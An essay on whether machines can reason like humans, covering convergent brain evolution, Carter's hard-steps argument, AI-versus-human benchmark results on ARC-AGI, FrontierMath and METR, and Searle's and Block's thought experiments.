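According to the review, birds and mammals evolved these features separately, which suggests that the features can evolve more than once and are hard to do without. A machine might therefore need something that does the same jobs, but not necessarily the same tissue.

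Most of the mammalian cortex has layers and columns. The equivalent region in birds, the pallium, looks more like a set of clusters. *Conscious birds* reports that researchers who traced the direction of individual nerve fibres found layers and columns there too, but only in the sensory areas. In *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that connections between two visual areas of the pigeon's pallium run both ways, as they do between visual areas in mammals, although one direction is much stronger. The same general wiring scheme can apparently work in brains with very different layouts.

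Birds and mammals may have inherited some of these similarities from their common ancestor. Both groups inherited a pallium from it, and biologists still disagree about which parts of the bird and mammal pallium correspond, as *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* explains. If both groups inherited a feature, it evolved only once, so it can't show that such features evolve easily.

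### Carter's argument from timing

The time evolution took to produce humans is another kind of evidence. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter compared the age of the Earth with the total time for which it can support life. By later estimates, the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will become too hot for life in roughly another billion, so people appeared after about four-fifths of the available time.

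Carter thought this was a strange coincidence. The time evolution needs on average to produce a civilisation depends on biology, while the time available depends on the Sun. There is no obvious reason for the two to be similar, so the average is probably either much shorter or much longer than the time available. If it were much shorter, most civilisations would appear on young planets, but ours didn't. Carter concluded that it is much longer, so that most planets like Earth run out of time and intelligent life is rare.

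He explained this rarity by what others now call hard steps. In Carter (2007), *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, a hard step is one that was "against the odds within the allowed time", meaning that evolution would normally take longer to make the change than the planet remains habitable. Carter's first candidates were the genetic code and the final breakthrough in the development of the brain.

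### Picking locks against the clock

The economist Robin Hanson used locks to explain what a series of hard steps would look like in hindsight. In his example, someone has to open five locks, one after another, by trying combinations at random. The locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. Many people try, each has only one hour, and you hear only from those who open all five.

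In Hanson's example of a successful attempt, the times were 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. You could guess from these which two locks were easy, but the last three took about equally long, even though one of them normally takes a hundred times as long as another. Anyone who spent much longer on the hardest lock ran out of time, so their attempt isn't among the successes.

The mathematics is fairly simple. If a step takes an average of τ years, and τ is much longer than the time available, the chance that it happens within the first t years is about t/τ. For n such steps in a row, the chance is proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that complete all the steps before time T runs out, the share that finish by time t is therefore:

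(t/T)ⁿ

The average waiting times cancel out, which is why the three hard locks look alike. People appeared after about 80% of the available time had passed. If there were one hard step, 80% of the planets where intelligence evolves in time would produce it at least this early. With n hard steps, the share is 0.8ⁿ. That gives 51% for three steps and 21% for seven, the figure that Shulman and Bostrom quote from Hanson. For 20 steps it is about 1%, and for 100 it is about two in ten billion.

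A 21% chance is too high to rule out seven steps, but the model does rule out hundreds. Human intelligence cannot have depended on constant improbable luck throughout the history of life, because that would almost certainly have used up nearly all the time available.

The model also implies that at most one hard step is likely to have happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, whatever makes human thinking different from an ape's. On successful planets, hard steps fall at random times and so tend to be spread out. If there were seven and the last one completed human intelligence, the other six could have happened at any time in the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that one of those six happened in the last 6 million years is about 6 × 6 ÷ 4,500, or 0.8%.

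But one hard step could be enough to make the evolution of intelligence very rare. The timing of evolution on Earth can limit how many hard steps there were, but not how unlikely each one was. The usual waiting times cancel out of the calculation, so a step that usually takes ten billion years leaves the same traces as one that usually takes a trillion times longer.

### Whether there were any hard steps

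Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether any of these events was improbable. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, and they are spaced fairly evenly, about 0.84 billion years apart on average. The hard-steps model predicts this pattern, and Mills and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the model attractive.

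But an event can look unique without being unlikely, because other lineages may have made the same change and then died out. Biologists long thought that the parts of cells that carry out photosynthesis had been acquired only once, by the ancestor of algae and plants more than a billion years ago. They then realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired similar parts separately, 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three species of these amoebas are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If the amoebas had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the change had happened twice.

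The first species to make an evolutionary change may also stop others from making it. Early life might have eaten or outcompeted any life that arose separately later. Modern humans may have displaced the Neanderthals in a similar way, though researchers still debate why the Neanderthals died out.

Mills and colleagues also answer Carter's claim that, if intelligence evolves easily, there is no obvious reason for people to have arrived so late. They think our ancestors had to wait for enough oxygen. The early atmosphere had almost none, and people need at least 53 to 59% of today's level to live somewhere permanently. Oxygen reliably reached that level only about 400 million years ago, so people could have lived on Earth for only the last 9% of its history. On this view, intelligence may have evolved fairly soon after conditions allowed it.

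They do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative needs oxygen to build up predictably on planets like Earth, and nobody knows whether it does. If it usually builds up too slowly or not at all, people were still lucky, but in their planet's geology. They suggest testing the idea by using telescopes to look for oxygen in the atmospheres of distant planets. If many older Earth-like planets have it, at least some of the supposed hard steps were easy.

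Researchers also disagree about how readily life begins, the first step toward intelligence. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, gives odds of about 13 to 1 that life starts quickly in conditions like Earth's, based on evidence that the ancestor of all present life lived 4.2 billion years ago. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, puts the probability above 0.91 if a quick start and a slow one are assumed equally likely beforehand, but he counts our existence as evidence, which supporters of the Self-Sampling Assumption may not accept. Brewer and colleagues conclude that life's early start on Earth does not rule out its being rare.

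Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, think evolution faced two great obstacles, the genetic code and symbolic language. A code is useless without something that can read it, and in living cells the instructions for building the reader are written in the code. The code and its reader had to develop together, which Prokopenko and colleagues argue is very difficult. They see a similar problem in language and conjecture that few planets with life get past both obstacles. Language would then be one hard step in our recent ancestry, which is the most that Carter's model makes likely.

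### What evolutionary luck would mean for engineers

Most of the proposed hard steps in the evolution of human intelligence are irrelevant to building a machine that reasons. Engineers do not have to start life, invent photosynthesis or wait for oxygen, so their job is no harder if those steps depended on luck in chemistry or geology.

Luck would be more worrying if evolution needed it to find a brain design that can reason. The evidence from octopuses and crows makes it less likely that evolution needed luck to get from simple nervous systems to clever animals, but it could still have needed luck to produce the first neurons and to take the final step to human intelligence. If designs that reason well are extremely rare, as in the Hard Intelligence scenario, engineers who copied evolution's method of random changes would have almost no chance of finding one.

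But engineers now mostly search in other ways. In 2010, Chalmers listed machine learning as a separate route to human-level AI. Training corrects each weight in a neural network individually, while natural selection relies on much cruder feedback, mainly which animals survive and reproduce. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes a similar change within nature, from trial and error by whole populations to learning that corrects itself more often and more efficiently. Using errors to guide each change may make it much easier to find a design that random mutation would almost never reach.

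If symbolic language was the hard step, as Prokopenko and colleagues suggest, large language models do not need to repeat it, because they learn from text written by people whose ancestors had already taken that step.

If human intelligence evolved by luck, that would be only slight evidence today against machines matching human reasoning. It would have mattered more in the 1970s, when Moravec was writing and there was little other evidence. Researchers can now test what trained systems do, which gives more direct evidence than the fossil record of how hard it is to build machines that reason.

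Shulman and Bostrom describe a kind of bad luck that Carter's model would not capture. On most planets, an early type of nervous system might evolve quickly, spread everywhere and leave no room for a better one, even though it could never develop into a human-level brain. Engineers could get stuck in a similar way by putting all their money into a method that works well at first and then stops improving. Unlike animals, though, they could abandon it and start again with another design.

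## How machines compare with people on tests of reasoning

The most direct way to compare machine and human reasoning is to give people and machines the same set of questions, called a benchmark. To understand a score, you need to know what the questions were, who the people were, and how the testers turned the answers into a percentage. You also need to know the date, because scores on some benchmarks have gone from almost zero to almost perfect within six months.

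ARC-AGI, a well-known series of benchmarks, tests whether a solver can work out an unfamiliar rule. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language and no knowledge of the world beyond basics such as counting and symmetry. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

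### A puzzle about holes

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) shows a puzzle from the second version of the test. The grid contains some coloured rectangles with holes in them and other shapes that also have holes. The solver has to give each of the other shapes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes.

Suppose the key has a blue rectangle with one hole and a red one with two. A solver who compares the example pairs sees that the other shapes change colour and that nothing moves. She may guess that big shapes turn red, until she finds a small red one. She may then guess that each shape takes the colour of the nearest rectangle, but another example rules that out. When she counts the holes, she finds that each shape takes the colour of the key rectangle with the same number of holes, which fits every example. If the key in the final grid has a green rectangle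 with two holes, she has to colour the two-holed shapes green, whatever colour they were in the examples.

Chollet and colleagues write that symbols like these, whose meaning comes only from the puzzle itself, had been a major challenge for the best AI systems. Other puzzles combine several rules or change a rule depending on a cue. In one, a cue such as the colour of the shapes' outline determines whether the solver stacks them on the left or the right.

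In May 2025, two versions of OpenAI's o3 solved 3.0% of the puzzles. This was the highest score that Chollet and colleagues list, and they treat any score below 5% as noise. By July 2026 the best score was 92.5%, according to *GPT-5.6 Series*, a page from the ARC Prize Foundation. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests.

### Which people the machines have overtaken

The foundation tested 407 people for ARC-AGI-2 in a conference room in San Diego. They had many different occupations, and neither occupation nor experience with mathematics, programming or puzzles clearly predicted how well they did. The foundation paid them $115 to $150 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, about nine or ten people attempted each puzzle. The foundation kept a puzzle only if at least two of them solved it within two attempts.

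When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, it means that the testers solved every puzzle between them. eWeek reports that the testers averaged 60%. The LessWrong forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* calculates an average of 53% or lower on the puzzles that ARC Prize uses to rank AI systems, since only about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved it. By either figure, a system that scores 92.5% does much better than the average tester.

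The average human score may understate what people can do. Participants had a fixed amount of time and earned money for each solution, so they had a reason to skip hard puzzles. The LessWrong post also suggests that some puzzles may have two or three equally good answers, in which case even a perfect solver would need luck. But ARC Prize's selection rule raises the human score. It excluded more than 300 candidate puzzles that fewer than two people had solved, so a machine gets no credit for any of those it could have solved.

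The choice of people matters just as much for ARC-AGI-1. Two people who tried its private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. In *H-ARC* (2024), online workers averaged 64% on a public set of puzzles, even with three attempts at each, though almost 99% of the puzzles were solved by at least one worker. A preview of o3 scored 88% in late 2024, well above the average online worker and well below the two testers. These comparisons are rough because the sets of puzzles differed.

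### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with short computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player knows the goal is to win, but not what counts as winning or what the keys do. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

The score depends on the number of actions. For each level that a machine completes, it is:

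(actions a typical successful person used ÷ actions the machine used)²

A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A machine that takes fewer actions than the person can earn up to 115% for a level, but at most 100% for a whole game. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15.

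At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Completing only the first of five levels in every game, at human speed, would have earned 6.7%, so even the best models could hardly play. *momom2's Shortform* objects that the scoring formula guarantees high scores for humans and penalizes anything below human performance. Because the formula squares efficiency, it does exaggerate progress. A machine that goes from needing ten times as many actions as a person to needing the same number becomes ten times as efficient, but its score rises a hundredfold.

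For the human comparison, the foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco, about ten for each game. It again kept a game only if at least two people finished it. The "typical successful person" in the formula is the median among those who completed the level, so people who got stuck have no effect on it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished the game in only 145 of 342 plays (42%) across the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. All ten players finished one of the games, but only two of 14 finished another.

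OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses records of human testers' games to estimate that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI benefits from a low human score, but the estimate is believable because testers left many games unfinished.

*VISTA* (2026) describes two other benchmarks that use quite different groups of people. For AI GameStore, a collection of games, the group was 106 people recruited online, and their median score on each game was set to 100. For Baby Vision, a test of visual skills, it was 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree, who each answered every question.

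| Test | People | Human result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, private puzzles | 2 testers | 97% and 98% |
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation puzzles | Online workers | 64% on average, with three attempts |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 407 members of the public | 60% on average, or 53% or lower on the ranking puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 members of the public | 48% on average, by OpenAI's estimate |
| AI GameStore | 106 people recruited online | Median set to 100 |
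| Baby Vision | 16 adults with degrees | 95% on mazes, 89.5% on tracing lines |

### One model, two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on which software connected it to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both setups. The standard software, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other software also kept Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condensed the game's history when it became too long.

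This memory affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7% with the memory and no extra reasoning, compared with 62.7% without the memory on its highest reasoning setting.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The software that ARC Prize used at the time discarded the model's reasoning after each action, and eventually its oldest moves too, so the model had to continue each game without a record of its earlier plans. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

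Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the standard software. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 62.7% with that same software, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

Chollet objects to software built for the benchmark or containing knowledge about it. But he accepts general settings available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Allowing these settings seems reasonable for a comparison with people, who also remember their plans between moves. The standard software is better for comparing one company's model with another's. Either way, Astra beat the estimated human average of 48%. That average comes from the public games, and people would probably have done worse on the harder private games Astra played.

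With its memory on, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games, but it acknowledges that Astra is now more efficient than people.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that people may one day date the arrival of AGI to around this model. ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, while much of what people reason about, such as whether to change careers, has neither.

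### Practice and leaks

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test questions or very similar ones. The model may then do well without being able to handle new questions. ARC Prize uses private puzzles for its rankings, which prevents the simplest kind of contamination.

The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes a less obvious way for a model to practise for a test. A developer can have the model invent new puzzles in the same format, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful ones. After millions of rounds, the test's private puzzles may look very much like ones the model has practised. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or on purpose.

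The training data for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think probably contained many puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark. Testers gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or saying which colour each number stands for. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours the benchmark uses. This does not show that it had seen the benchmark's private puzzles.

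The machine that scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 may have practised on thousands of similar puzzles, while the human testers were seeing them for the first time. People would probably improve with practice too.

ARC-AGI-3 makes this kind of preparation harder. Only 25 of its 135 games are public, and the private ones use different mechanics by design. The foundation wants to rank only systems not specially prepared for the test, but testers who reach a model over the internet can't inspect its training data. Even so, Astra's result is evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines would fail on constantly renewed tests, because practice on the public games would have been of limited help with the private ones.

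### Bad questions

Some test questions have mistakes in them, and others reward the wrong skill. In 2020, competitors together solved 49% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, mostly with programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules. Chollet and colleagues therefore removed puzzles that could be solved this way when they made ARC-AGI-2. In at least one level of ARC-AGI-3, an unlucky early choice made it impossible to match the best human score, so the foundation changed the human baseline from the second-best player to the median.

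Errors in the answer key are more serious, because a machine can then lose the point for a correct solution. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Scores from before the correction are therefore hard to compare with later ones.

### Mathematics with and without an answer key

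Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, consists of research-level mathematics problems, each with a definite answer that a computer can check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the Astra model scored 98% on this tier. The corrected version of FrontierMath has 43 Tier 4 problems, so Astra missed about one.

A human average would be of little use here, because most adults could not solve any of these problems and most mathematicians could solve only those close to their own field. A score of 98% across many fields is probably higher than any one mathematician could reach in a reasonable time. But the test checks only the final answer, so a model could guess the right formula from a few small cases without being able to produce the proof that a mathematics journal would require.

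Nobody knows the answer to an open problem, so there is no answer key that could be wrong and no solution the model could have already seen. A model that solves one has succeeded where everyone who tried before had failed. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved one of these problems, the cycle double cover conjecture. According to the conjecture, if closing any single road in a network of towns never cuts one part off from another, you can choose a set of round trips that together use every road exactly twice. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this since the 1970s.

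OpenAI mentions this result only as an example of what the model can do, and does not describe how anyone checked the proof. A claim like this needs independent checking, because a long proof can contain a mistake its author missed. The mistake in Kempe's proof about map colouring, for example, went unnoticed for 11 years.

A computer can do part of the work of checking a mathematical proof. Mathematicians can write the proof in a programming language called Lean, and a small program then checks that every step follows from the ones before. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released, many of them with Lean proofs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Outsiders can check the Lean proofs without having to trust OpenAI, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement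 in Lean means the same as the original problem. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so those results remain unverified until specialists have read them.

### Tasks that take people hours

Most of these tests consist of short, separate problems. The research organisation METR tries to measure how well AI systems handle longer work, mostly in software. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI system, and fits a curve to show how the system's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The system's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. A system with a four-hour horizon may need only ten minutes for a task that takes people four hours.

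A 50% success rate is too low for most work, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

If a model made fatal mistakes at a constant rate and got through 289 minutes of work half the time, it would get through 93 minutes 80% of the time, because 0.5 to the power of 93/289 is 0.8. The measured 80% figure for Opus 4.5 was less than a third of that, so it must have failed some fairly short tasks that such a model would have managed, while completing some very long ones.

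Longer horizons are also harder to measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached "at least 16 hours". If a system completes nearly all the longest tasks, it fails too few to show where its limit is. The measurements therefore can't show whether the newest systems can do a week of skilled work or much less.

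### Research that the experts rejected

Scientific research is harder to mark than a puzzle, because someone has to judge whether the question, the method and the conclusion fit together. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent is an AI system that can take many steps by itself, such as writing and running programs. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when the researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol.

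The original authors knew the questions better than anyone else, but they also had their own answers in mind and might have been harder to please than a stranger. Two papers are also a very small sample. Unlike ARC Prize, the experiment had no human comparison group, so we don't know how often the authors would have rejected work by other researchers who started from the same questions. Reviewers at leading conferences reject most submissions.

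The agents could do the programming but fell short on the rest. A system that scores 98% on problems with definite answers may therefore be much worse at deciding which experiments are worth running.

### Uneven ability

The ARC-AGI-3 paper suggests that this pattern arises because current reasoning models can automate work in a field if their training covered it well and a computer can check exactly whether an answer is right. Programming and much of mathematics meet both conditions, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts marked by a computer, but a computer cannot mark a research plan in this way.

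How well people reason also depends on what they are reasoning about, although the same paper claims that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the subject. In 1985, the psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak found that people are much better at applying an "if … then" rule when it is about permission, such as who may enter a country, than when it is abstract. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) cites Cheng and Holyoak's work as a reason to test each ability with several different kinds of task, for people as well as for machines.

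But a machine can be uneven in ways that would be surprising in a person. In early tests of ARC-AGI-3, researchers at Duke University used three public games to develop software that helps models play. With this software, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, TR87. On the game BP35, it scored 0% with or without the software. Only two of 14 people finished BP35, but the ten best players all completed at least six of its nine levels, so even those who did not finish had learned most of how the game worked, while the model had learned almost nothing.

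Machines' abilities are more uneven than people's, so a high score on one test is weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than it would be of a person's. You can safely assume that a person who can prove new theorems can also follow a recipe or notice that they have misunderstood a question, but you would have to test a machine for each of these abilities separately.

### A framework with ten abilities

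Burnell and colleagues, who did this work at Google DeepMind, propose a way to organise such tests. Their framework divides human thinking into ten abilities:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting distractions
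- problem solving
- social cognition, which means interpreting other people and responding suitably

The last two combine several of the others. The framework covers what a system can do, not how, so a machine could qualify without working like a brain. It doesn't settle whether equal scores would show equal reasoning.

Testers first give an AI system many tasks for each of ten abilities, preferably private tasks that an independent organisation has verified. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the system beats on each ability. They keep the ten percentages separate, so a poor score in learning is visible even when the score in mathematics is excellent.

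Burnell and colleagues want the human sample to represent adults who have at least finished secondary school, which is a more precise comparison group than most definitions of human-level AI give. One milestone they describe is a system that scores above the human median on all ten abilities. Very few people would reach this milestone, though it may sound like average performance. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, would be above the median on all of them. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the actual share would be larger, but still far below half.

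The framework offers a way to measure human-level reasoning, but it does not yet show how close any machine is to it. When Burnell and colleagues published it in March 2026, their example profiles used hypothetical systems and a hypothetical human sample. None of the ten abilities yet had the human baseline specified in the framework. Burnell and colleagues think useful tests already exist for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but they see large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

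The ARC tests provide some human scores for reasoning, problem solving and a kind of learning. But the people who took them were volunteers in two Californian cities, not a representative sample of adults, and each spent only about 90 minutes on the test. People take months or years to learn a trade or a language, and none of these tests measures whether a machine can keep learning for that long.

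## Whether equal performance shows equal reasoning

A benchmark score measures how many of a machine's answers are correct, not how the machine reached them. Two pupils can likewise hand in identical correct answers when one has worked them out and the other has copied them. Searle and Block each imagined a system that answers perfectly without the thinking we would expect. The two examples challenge different claims about machines, though people often cite them together.

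### Searle's Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, was responding to programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Readers conclude that he didn't eat it, though the story never mentions this. A program by Roger Schank's group at Yale could answer questions of this kind too, and some researchers claimed that it literally understood the stories. Searle's counterexample runs as follows:

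1. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with some Chinese writing and a rule book in English.
2. People outside pass him more Chinese symbols. The rules tell him which symbols to pass back, and he recognises each one only by its shape.
3. The symbols coming in are stories and questions, and the symbols going out are answers, but he doesn't know this.
4. The rules are so good that nobody could distinguish his answers from a native speaker's.
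5. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
6. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, whatever the program is.

The most popular reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that if the man memorised the rule book and did all the work in his head, he would contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* also covers the virtual mind reply, that running the program might create a second mind that understands Chinese even though the man does not. Searle objects that the only reason to believe in this second mind is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough to show understanding is the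 point in dispute.

Searle is right that the reply to his Chinese room argument does not prove that anything in the room understands. But he relies on our intuition that nothing there could understand, which comes from imagining a man with a book. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, a language model with 405 billion weights, does roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it produces. A man doing one operation a second would need about 25,000 years per token, and nobody has reliable intuitions about a process like that.

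Another reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms. Searle says the man could do the computer's job here too, since the camera's signals would reach him as more meaningless symbols. A third reply has the program simulate the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines the man opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He thinks neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the pipes copy the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce understanding. He does not say what gives the brain this power.

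Large language models are neural networks, not rule books. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* includes a reply based on such networks, which Searle answered by imagining a gym full of people who each do the work of one unit, none of whom knows Chinese. In 1990, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland responded by describing a man waving a magnet in a dark room. Light consists of electromagnetic waves, and the moving magnet produces them too, but the room stays dark because these waves oscillate far too slowly to be visible. In the same way, understanding might be a kind of computation even if we can't see any understanding in Searle's room.

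### Block's lookup table

In 1981, Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that is much simpler than a language model:

1. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite.
2. They keep only the conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would.
3. An interrogator types a sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence.
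4. The interrogator types again. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, prints the next line of one of them, and continues like this for the hour.

The machine has a sensible reply to anything the interrogator could type, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We can't judge the man's own chess ability from these games, even though he plays brilliantly in them.

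Block would credit a machine with its own intelligence if engineers built it with general methods for learning and solving problems, just as we credit children and not their parents. His argument therefore doesn't imply, as someone might object, that every machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers. He would also accept intelligent Martians whose minds worked very differently from ours. He rules out only certain ways of producing good answers, such as looking them all up.

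*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's use of language, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, a better test of behaviour should reveal this. But the programmers can prepare the machine for a test of any length, so it is hard to see what that test would be.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store too many replies. If an interrogator had only 1,000 possible sentences to choose from and typed 30 of them in an hour, the programmers would have to prepare for 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't undermine Block's point, which is only that good answers and intelligence are different things. But for the same reason, no language model can work like his machine. Llama, with its 405 billion weights, cannot store a reply to every possible conversation,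 so it has to construct most of its replies from something more general.

### What the two examples threaten

Searle assumes that the Chinese room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument gives no reason to expect machines to reason badly. He says he has no objection to using computers as tools for studying the mind, and denies only that a program is enough for understanding. Someone who thinks that real reasoning requires understanding can also use the argument against machine reasoning, but on that view a machine's performance, even at proving theorems, is no evidence of whether it reasons.

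Block's example is a stronger objection to the claim that machines reason. A machine that looks up a correct conclusion has not drawn it from anything. We need to know something about how a particular machine works to tell whether it reasons in this fuller sense. Unlike Searle's argument, Block's leaves open whether machines that don't use lookup tables reason, so research on their inner workings can affect the answer.

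### Turing's test, passed

A language model has passed a standard version of the imitation game. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students and 158 online workers. Interrogators had five minutes to exchange typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then had to say which was the person.

| Machine | Interrogators who judged it to be the human |
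|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, told to play a character | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, basic instructions | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 21% |

Turing predicted that interrogators would correctly tell the machine from the human no more than 70% of the time. Interrogators did so 27% of the time when GPT-4.5 played a character. Even against ELIZA, which mostly spots keywords and turns the user's sentences into questions, they did so only 77% of the time. Some took ELIZA for the human because they thought an AI would never be so rude.

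The character was a shy 19-year-old who liked video games, used slang and usually replied in fewer than five words. The model was also told not to show wide knowledge. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They rarely based their verdicts on what a player knew, but those who judged a player human because the player didn't know something were right more often than most. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test directly measures how humanlike a machine seems, not its intelligence. The 73% is therefore weak evidence about reasoning, though good evidence that a model can pass for a person in a short chat.

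### The dispute in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue in the journal *Nature* that the answer is yes. They define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, with good performance in many different areas. According to Johnson, who wrote about the article for the University of California San Diego, they look at three levels of evidence:

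- At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation.
- At the expert level, it can win gold medals in academic olympiads, solve PhD-level problems in several fields, and reason competently about creative and practical matters.
- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues think current language models have reached the first two levels. They consider the third unnecessary for intelligence, since hardly any people reach it and we still call the rest intelligent. We infer that other people understand from what they say and do, usually on much weaker evidence than the models provide, so Chen and colleagues think fairness requires the same inference for machines.

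They also answer objections. Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, quotes several of these answers in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and its readers raised some of the difficulties in the last column.

| Objection | Chen and colleagues' answer | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Models confidently state false things. | People have false memories and biases too. | An expert can often tell you where her knowledge runs out. |
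| Models have no body. | An alien that spoke to us only by radio could be intelligent, and paralysis did not make Stephen Hawking less so. | Hawking had a body, and intelligence may require learning from what happens when you act. |
| Models do not set their own goals. | The Oracle of Delphi answered only when someone asked. | People use intelligence to form new goals when their situation changes. |
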